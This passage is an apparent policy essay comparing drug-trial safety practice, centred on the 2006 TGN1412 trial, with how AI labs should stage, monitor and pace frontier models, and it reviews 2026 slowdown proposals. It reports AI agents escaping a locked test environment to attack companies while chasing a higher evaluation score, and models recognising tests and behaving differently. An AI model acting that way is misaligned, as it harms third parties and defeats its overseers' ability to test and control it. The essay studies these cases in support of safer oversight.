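The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) describes the evidence a company should have from tests on animals and on cells, including human cells, before it gives a new drug to people. The company has to justify its choice of animal, because a drug may act differently in a species whose version of the drug's target differs from the human one. Researchers look for the highest dose that does the animals no observable harm, called the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL).

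The rest of the application concerns the experiment itself:

| Part of the plan | What the company specifies |
|---|---|
| Starting dose | For healthy volunteers, normally a dose too low to have the drug's intended effect |
| Escalation | The largest increase from one group to the next, and a maximum exposure |
| Monitoring | Checks for likely reactions, and routine checks of heart, breathing and blood |
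| Stopping rules | For example, dosing stops after a serious reaction in one volunteer, or severe reactions in two of the same group |
| Responsibilities | Who reviews the results and decides whether to continue |
| Facilities | Resuscitation equipment, trained staff and access to intensive care |

The routine checks directly answer Premise 3 because they are meant to catch unexpected effects unrelated to the drug's known properties. A nurse who measures blood pressure will notice a dangerous fall whatever caused it.

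A drug company must apply for a formal amendment to exceed the maximum exposure or shorten the review between groups, whereas Google can adjust its alert thresholds for AI models privately. Volunteers must also give informed consent, and an ethics committee reviews what the researchers plan to tell them.

### From a few volunteers to thousands of patients

Phase 1 trials usually involve a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and test what doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

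Most drug candidates fail along the way. An analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 by BIO, a US biotechnology trade association, implies that of every 100 drugs entering phase 1, about 52 reach phase 2, 15 reach phase 3, 9 are submitted for approval and 8 are approved. Many of the others fail because they don't work well enough, so these figures don't measure danger. But they show that regulators routinely allow experiments whose outcome nobody can predict.

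Some hazards get through all three phases. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. The chance of seeing even one case among 3,000 trial patients is

1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%.

Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug.

### The TGN1412 trial

In 2006, a review of this kind failed badly in London. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody (a protein that attaches to one particular target) that could directly activate the immune system's T cells by binding to a receptor on them called CD28. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, expected it to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

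TeGenero tested the antibody on monkeys because the species that toxicologists usually study lack its binding site. According to Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park*, the monkeys showed no adverse effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram. The first human dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times lower. TeGenero planned to raise this to 0.5, 2 and then 5 milligrams per kilogram, with a new group of eight men at each level and at least 14 days of observation between groups. In each group, six men would receive the drug and two a placebo.

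The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) traces how TeGenero's trial won approval. The ethics committee received a letter, on TeGenero's headed paper, which said that the risk of cytokine release was low but couldn't be completely excluded. Cytokines are signalling proteins, and their sudden release can cause inflammation throughout the body. The medical assessor at the MHRA, the UK's drug regulator, did not question the use of healthy volunteers or the short gap between doses. The ethics committee asked how the researchers had calculated the payment, whether they would screen for tuberculosis, and whether they could simplify the information sheet, but it did not question the plan to dose eight men within two hours.

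The first of the six men in the treatment group received the drug at 08:00 on 13 March. The others followed at ten-minute intervals, and all had received it by 09:00. The hospital doctors who took over the men's care, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), describe what happened next in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*.

| Time after each man's dose | Event |
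|---|---|
| 50–90 minutes | Severe headache in five of the six |
| 57–95 minutes | Muscle pain in the lower back in all six |
| 3.5–4.7 hours | A fall in blood pressure in all six |
| 12–16 hours | Transfer to intensive care |

The men's lungs and kidneys began to fail, and their blood clotted abnormally. Two of them needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but one had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. Neither man on the placebo became ill.

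Blood samples showed an early warning sign, a rise in the median level of one inflammatory protein from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour. But the plan was to send the samples to a private laboratory elsewhere, so the doctors did not have the results in time to use them.

The MHRA suspended the trial the next day. Investigators found no contamination or manufacturing errors. The staff had followed the approved plan, so the fault lay in the plan and the review that passed it.

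### Whether anyone could have predicted the reaction

Pharmafile distinguishes an unpredicted effect from an unpredictable one. The official reports called the reaction unpredicted, while some commentators called it unpredictable. TeGenero's animal and laboratory studies had met the regulations of the time, and it took researchers six years to work out the science, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. Both facts support something like the practical version of Premise 1.

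There were clues, however. The evidence that the antibody acted mainly on regulatory T cells came from rodents. The Royal Statistical Society points out that this selectivity was surprising, because most T cells carry CD28, and suspects that the failure to investigate it properly was the root cause of the disaster. The review article *TGN1412* adds that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have made the company more cautious.

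Researchers later reproduced the reaction in the laboratory. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes fixing the antibody in place and exposing human white blood cells to it, which made the cells release large amounts of cytokines. A similar test before the trial might have prevented the reaction in the volunteers, but these procedures were new, and a reviewer might not have thought to ask for them.

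The reviewers could have prevented most of the harm without knowing the explanation. They already knew that cytokine release was possible, and they could have asked TeGenero to wait a day after the first dose before giving the next.

### Starting lower and dosing one person first

A group of experts appointed by the UK government and led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, made 22 recommendations, according to Day's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (2006). For novel, potentially high-risk drugs, the group advised giving the first dose to one person and waiting for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The European guideline now treats this as the normal approach for every group in an early trial. If the trial includes a placebo, one more volunteer may receive it at the same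 time.

Regulators also changed how companies choose a starting dose. TeGenero had taken a dose that monkeys tolerated and divided it by a safety factor. For riskier drugs, companies now often start from the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in people.

One way to estimate the MABEL is to calculate how many of the target receptors the drug will fill. In the simplest model of binding, the share filled is

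C/(C + K),

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* reports that TGN1412's first dose filled about 90%, which corresponds to C = 9K. For drugs that activate their target, it recommends a first dose that fills much less than 10%. Even 10% corresponds to C = K/9, so in this model the concentration should have been at least 81 times lower.

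The MABEL is a prediction and can be wrong. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes a cancer drug with two targets. In laboratory tests, the drug began to kill cells at a concentration 300 times lower than the one needed to bind to 10% of the first target, and 40,000 times lower than the one needed to bind to 10% of the second. A starting dose based on 10% binding would have been far too high, so the researchers used the cell-killing test to set it.

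Dosing one person first requires much less knowledge of how the drug works. Suppose each of six volunteers has a probability p of a severe reaction, and that any reaction appears before the next dose. If all six receive the drug together, the expected number of severe reactions is 6p. If one person receives it first, and the other five only if that person stays well, the expected number is

p + 5p(1 − p).

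When p is 1, as it seems to have been for TGN1412, this precaution reduces the expected number of people harmed from six to one, even if nobody predicted the reaction. When p is 0.1, the expected number falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. The precaution therefore works well against reactions that nearly everyone has, but does little against rare ones.

The Royal Statistical Society also considered treating the volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on the placebo. Six pairs would have required five waits between pairs, so waiting a day each time would have added less than a week to a trial that already allowed 14 days between groups.

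Delayed reactions are harder to guard against. In 1993, five people died in a trial of fialuridine, an antiviral drug, after tests on several species had not revealed the danger. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to a transporter found only in humans, which let the drug damage mitochondria. The harm took weeks to appear, so watching one volunteer for a day would not have revealed it. In 2016, a volunteer in France died after repeated doses of another experimental drug, BIA 10-2474. European regulators then extended their guideline to trials that combine several stages, such as single and repeated doses.

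### The coding agent's first exposure

The coding agent's lab could use much of this method without knowing what its agent will learn. People outside the project could review the plan, including the machines, permissions and tests, and the results that would stop the run. The lab could start with a single copy of the agent working on invented data.

The change from NOAEL to MABEL also suggests how to choose that first exposure. A cautious lab would start a new agent with the least access that lets it do anything useful, and widen that access in steps. A lab that reasoned as TeGenero did might instead rely on its previous agent's record. If that agent had worked safely on the systems of 50 customers, the lab might give the new one access to the systems of five. But the new agent may differ from the old one in some way that matters, as people differed from monkeys.

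Launching 1,000 copies before anyone has read the first copy's alerts would repeat the mistake of 13 March. The wait between the first copy and the rest has to be longer than the monitoring delay and long enough for problems to develop. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed behaviour that tended to appear in long sessions.

A first stage without serious incidents can also be followed by a stage with many. An agent that caused a serious incident in 1% of sessions would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 sessions without one. So after 300 clean sessions, the lab can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but a rate just under that could still produce nearly 30 incidents in the next 3,000 sessions. Before each expansion, the lab should check that it could undo the damage from that many incidents.

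Stopping a test shouldn't require statistical proof of harm. In the TGN1412 trial, six men received the drug and two received salt water, and all six who received the drug fell ill. The Royal Statistical Society calculated that if the drug had been harmless and six of the eight men had fallen ill anyway, the probability that all six were in the treatment group would have been 1 in 28. That is only modest evidence by the usual standards of statistics, but nobody doubted the cause, because men who receive salt water don't suddenly develop organ failure. Similarly, if one copy of the agent breaks out of its isolated machine, the lab should stop every copy.

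Someone outside the company should also be able to order a stop. The MHRA could suspend TeGenero's trial without the company's agreement, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to stop.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A defender of the argument could object that drug regulators review a drug before the first human dose, not before it is synthesized. If training a network is like synthesizing a drug, the comparison supports a review before anyone uses the model, but not before training. The objection is fair for a model that only produces text on an isolated machine, but weaker for the coding agent, which issues commands from the first day of training. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so the first exposure came before any release.

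That break-in also shows that an AI system may harm people who never agreed to take part. TGN1412 could injure only the men who received it, and they had consented, though as far as the Royal Statistical Society knew, nobody had told them explicitly that only two of the eight would get the placebo. Unlike a dose of a drug, a stolen model can be copied. A thief with the weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and no regulator can stop them the way it could stop a drug trial.

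A model has no equivalent of a stable dose, because its abilities change with its tools, running time and further training. The European guideline requires the material used in the main animal and laboratory studies to represent what volunteers will receive. Similarly, an AI lab that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one has to show that the two are similar enough for the test results to apply.

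Smaller models are the closest equivalent to laboratory animals, but they may lack the ability that makes a larger model dangerous, just as most laboratory species lacked TGN1412's binding site. Unlike drugs, models can also recognize tests and sometimes behave differently in them.

Delay carries risks in both fields. Patients may die while they wait for a good drug, and an AI lab that waits may fall behind a less careful competitor. The European guideline says that companies should not compromise safety for speed or logistical reasons, and it applies to every company running such trials in the EU. An AI lab that voluntarily adopted the same rule on its own would have no assurance that its rivals would follow it.

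### Proposals for drug-style approval of AI

In 2023, the researcher Gary Marcus recommended to Congress an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined how the FDA's methods could apply to foundation models, large general-purpose models that other products build on. It also discussed the limits of those methods, and noted that reviewers would have to consider where people use a system, how competent they are, and whether they can choose to avoid it.

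Review before sale is attractive partly because it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do?* explains that the manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it, so the public does not have to wait for harm and then prove it. Ladkin's rule for the neural network in the airliner assigned the burden of proof in the same way.

Libertarian organizations quickly opposed licensing AI. The AI Now Institute (2024) argued more specifically that the FDA's approach suits particular applications better than foundation models. It may be impossible to identify every possible harm from a general model in advance, and the methods of financial regulators might fit better. The FDA's record supports the claim that its approach suits particular applications. It had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified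 Safe* (2024), and each has a stated medical use.

This criticism resembles Premise 3. It is a strong argument against a single certificate that a general model is safe for everything, but a weaker one against approving a limited first use. The MHRA could have reduced the harm from TGN1412 without a list of everything the drug might do, because the trial took place in one clinic with a few men. *Certified Safe* supports seriously considering approval for frontier AI, but recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply it to the leading models.

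The idea returned in October 2026, when *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, had called for such a system. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that persuading the FDA to accept a new drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least a similar requirement. The same article reports that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A company can therefore hold back a product without a regulator, but Hinton's proposal would not rely on the company being willing to do so.

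Hinton's requirement would apply before release, which is too late for hazards that arise in training or internal use. Amodei has proposed a government power to block dangerous training runs, which would apply earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, borrows from nuclear safety and biosafety instead of drug approval. Government agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards for each, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. Someone would still have to assign a new model to a level before knowing everything it can do. A regulator following the example of drug trials would start the model under strict safeguards and relax them only as evidence came in.

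## Whether unpredictability favours caution or building to find out

If the practical version of Premise 1 is true, nobody can currently work out, before training, what the coding agent will do. That alone doesn't settle whether the lab should train it. A drug regulator faces a similar choice, and may allow or forbid an experiment with an unpredictable result depending on what could go wrong and how well the researchers could limit the harm.

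A cook who can't predict how a new soup will taste should try a spoonful, because that carries almost no risk and answers the question. Someone who can't identify a wild mushroom is equally ignorant but should not taste it, because it may kill them. It may also give no warning, since death caps reportedly taste pleasant and the symptoms take hours to appear.

People who agree that a neural network's hazards cannot be analyzed before training still disagree about whether to build more powerful models. Anthropic builds frontier models partly to find out how they behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think nobody should build much more powerful ones. The two sides disagree mostly about how much harm a mistake would do and whether tests would reveal the danger before any harm occurred.

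### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a well-known general case for building to find out in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticized "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. He argued that people discover many dangers only by using a technology, so the rule would stop them from learning how to avoid those dangers. It could also make them less safe, because new technologies often replace more dangerous old ones.

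Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing particular dangers) from resilience (the ability to recover from whatever happens). He thought anticipation worked well against predictable dangers, but he generally preferred resilience and many small trials for the rest.

AI companies give a more specific reason to build. Anthropic argued in 2023 that its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems with nearly human abilities, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he considers today's models an almost endless source of insight.

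Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring other cures sooner, postponing it means that some people will die who would have been saved, though nobody can say who they are.

The argument from better evidence applies at every level of capability. Next year's models will probably teach researchers more about later systems than today's can, and a lab could always give that as a reason to continue. Trial and error therefore needs a limit. Writing about nuclear power in 1980, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error is suitable only if errors are likely to be small and quickly noticed.

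### What a trial is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on Goodin's two conditions. Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected result of a decision. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case it pays 10. Otherwise it loses 1,000. Building at once is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5.

Not building is worth zero, so a lab that knew nothing more should leave the project alone. Now suppose that a trial costs 1, does no harm and always reveals the danger if there is one. The lab runs the trial and builds only if the result is clean. This plan is worth

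0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

The trial makes an otherwise bad project worth pursuing. The lab doesn't need a good estimate of the danger, because running the trial is the best choice whenever the probability of danger is between 0.1% and 90%. If trials were always this cheap, harmless and reliable, unpredictability would be a good reason to run them.

But a trial can cause the loss it was supposed to prevent. If it does so with probability r when the danger is real, the plan is worth

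8.5 − 50r,

which is positive only if r is below 0.17. This limit depends heavily on the probability of danger. If that probability were 50% instead of 5%, r would have to be below 0.008.

A trial can also miss the danger. Let d be the probability that the trial reveals a real danger, provided it hasn't already triggered the loss. If the trial misses it, the lab builds and loses 1,000. The plan is now worth

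50d(1 − r) − 41.5.

| Chance of detecting a real danger (d) | Worth of the plan if the trial is harmless | Highest acceptable chance of triggering the loss (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 17% |
| 95% | 6.0 | 12.6% |
| 90% | 3.5 | 7.8% |
| 85% | 1.0 | 2.4% |
| 80% | −1.5 | None |

A test that catches four dangers out of five is worthless here, because the lab shouldn't build even after a clean result. The probability of danger would still be about 1%, which is slightly too high when the possible loss is 100 times the gain.

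Each extra percentage point of missed dangers adds 0.5 to the lab's losses, while each extra point of false alarms adds less than 0.1. A lab choosing between two tests should therefore accept up to about five more points of false alarms to reduce missed dangers by one point.

Nobody knows the real values of r and d for the coding agent. Both probably get worse as models improve. A more capable agent is more likely to escape from an isolated machine, which raises r, and to recognize a test and behave differently in it, which can lower d.

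### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why someone who expects to learn more should be reluctant to do anything irreversible. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural land.

Suppose that developing a valley will either gain 10 or lose 8, with equal probability. Starting today gains 1 on average. If a study will show next year which outcome to expect, the developer can instead wait and build only if it predicts a gain, which is worth 5 on average. The freedom to decide later is therefore worth 4, minus whatever the delay costs. Economists call this an option value. If the developer could restore the valley at no cost, they would not need to wait for the study.

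Waiting can also be better than a trial. In the AI example, suppose another year of safety research would show for certain whether the project is dangerous, but would reduce its payoff from 10 to 8. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. A perfectly reliable trial today is worth 8.5 − 50r, where r is the chance that the trial triggers a real danger, so the lab should wait if r is more than about 2%.

This assumes that the lab will learn something while it waits. If the research has only a 50% chance of settling the question, and the lab won't build without an answer, waiting is worth 3.8. If the lab can learn only by building, waiting is worth nothing. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that researchers would have had little to do with the time. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers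 have informative models to study.

Competition complicates the choice, because a rival might build the same project without any trial. If the rival is equally likely to do so whether or not the lab waits, this danger is a reason to hurry only if going ahead would make the rival more careful or help protect people from what the rival builds. Amodei thinks a leading company can do both, for example by showing recruits and customers that safer practices are possible. He also accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

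Many environmental laws and treaties express a similar concern through the precautionary principle. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By this standard, the coding agent's lab may train the agent, but it can't refuse to isolate its machines on the grounds that nobody has proved the agent dangerous.

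Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. If that person must show before training that a network will behave safely, and the practical version of Premise 1 is true, nobody may train one. Wildavsky attacked a similar rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that a strong precautionary principle would forbid inaction too, since inaction also carries risks, such as leaving diseases uncured.

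Sunstein's objection is good when the risks on each side are similar, but weaker when only one side includes the permanent loss of everything. It is terrible when people die waiting for a cure, but the survivors can still decide to build the technology later.

### Tests before and after a system becomes dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any trial could meet the conditions in the example. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide the development of AI into two periods, Before and After. AI systems in the Before period are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, while those in the After period could do so if they preferred. Researchers can learn from failed tests only in the first period, but their methods must work in the second.

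They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. His supporters could first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so even if he behaved well, his supporters would learn little about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into thinking that it has real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that is easy to fool differs from one that can build a weapon or an escape route and understand it in detail. Researchers might instead read an AI's internal state and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could safely test the theory on an AI that had such an opportunity.

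In the example, a test in the first period has a low d for the dangers of the second period, and a test in the second period has an r close to 1 if the AI is misaligned. If the possible loss is everyone's death, neither test is worth running as a way to decide whether to build a superintelligence.

Bellot and colleagues proved that two AIs can act identically in one setting and differently when that setting changes. This independently supports the claim that good behaviour may not carry over to new settings. The separate claim that a single failure would kill everyone is much more contested, and unpredictability alone doesn't establish it.

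The division into two periods may also be too sharp. Long before an AI could kill everyone, it will have real opportunities to do smaller kinds of harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real company, so researchers can learn from the episode what those models do when an opportunity isn't staged. Still, bad behaviour is stronger evidence of danger than good behaviour is of safety. If Bob abuses his power over the town, nobody should give him an army, but if he governs it well, he may only be waiting until he has one.

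The argument also makes a short pause less useful, because anything researchers learn during it still comes from the first period. More time helps only if they use it to develop a theory that still works in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with strong theories occasionally succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but think AI researchers have no comparable theory.

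Even a very successful theory may not be enough. They point out that Newton's mechanics makes excellent predictions at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light. One of the few early clues to this failure was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have needed great confidence to forbid a high-speed mission on that basis, and they doubt a real regulator would have realized a ban was necessary. They conclude that humanity should back away from superintelligence altogether.

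### Training, internal use, release and scaling up

A decision to "build" combines several steps that the lab could take separately, some of which are much easier to reverse than others. Scaling up here means making a much stronger successor, either with a larger training run or with the agent's own help.

| Step | What the lab can reverse | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on isolated machines | It can return to an earlier checkpoint or delete the weights | Harm outside the machines, or theft of the weights |
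| Internal use | It can withdraw access and undo recorded changes to code | Leaked secrets, and the effects of faults nobody noticed |
| Release | It can switch off a model that runs on its own computers | Harm to customers, or publication of the weights |
| Scaling up | It can delete the successor | The knowledge of how to build it |

Strict isolation makes training a fairly safe trial, but not a harmless one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents involved in the July break-in escaped a locked testing environment while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They attacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

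Nobody was hurt in the break-in and the economic damage was minimal, so the companies could learn from the error and recover, as Wildavsky would have wanted. But Amodei argues that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is roughly right, a lab can't assume that a kind of test it ran safely last year is still safe.

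Ideally, the coding agent's lab would learn all it could from each step before taking one that was harder to reverse. But AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, so scaling up can begin during internal use. By the time a fault appears, the agent may already have written part of its successor's training code.

### Proposals to slow development in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that research. As The Decoder points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause, and they disagree among themselves on other points.

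The signatories' request is an argument from option value. Developing a means of slowing down commits nobody to using it, but without one, governments may be unable to slow development when they need to. They say every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI, in a statement of support that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepts that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

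Amodei's November 2026 proposals are more specific. He still wants the risk assessments and the power to block training that he had asked for earlier, but he also wants a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could be extended. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves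 the classifiers that detect misuse.

A waiting period between internal use and scaling up is sensible because some faults appear only with use, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. Two or three months would give staff a much better chance of noticing such faults before the model influenced its successor. But a fixed wait can end before anyone understands the test results, so it would work best alongside the power to block the next training run.

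Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after seeing the 14-day wait, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure.

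Häggström imagines that a runaway process of AI improving AI would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could make a real difference, provided the companies spent the time finding and fixing faults. Häggström still considers any pace of development too fast while nobody knows where the danger begins.

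If one AI company stops development alone, its rivals can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability worldwide while letting people keep using current, safe applications. If governments could enforce the treaty, rivals would have to stop too.

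OpenAI's leaders have proposed a policy between waiting and halting. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This would apply a strong version of the precautionary principle to scaling up, but companies could still use the systems they already have.

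David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that Amodei's rules would amount to "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He argues that the large labs can absorb the fixed costs but the makers of many small, specialized models can't. In the worked example, a project that might return 10 could easily afford a compulsory trial costing 1, but the same trial would end a project that could return only 0.5, even if that project was harmless.

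This objection is partly about which models the rules should cover. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which Sacks conceded that some ideas in a draft bill could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies. The draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold he expected would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Parekh describes Amodei's November framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the complaint. However, small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

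Sacks also doubts that the danger is as great as Amodei believes. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In September he argued that the labs could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

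Under liability, people can try things without permission but must pay for the harm they cause. This suits errors that a company can afford to put right. It works less well for very large losses, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If the company in the example has only 100 to lose, building at once is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

to the company, although it is worth −40.5 once everyone's losses count. The company would still prefer a harmless and reliable trial, which is worth 8.5 to it. But it would also run a trial with a 50% chance of triggering a real danger, since this would be worth 6 to the company and −16.5 overall.

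Letting the labs set the pace raises a similar incentive problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. By early December, according to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.
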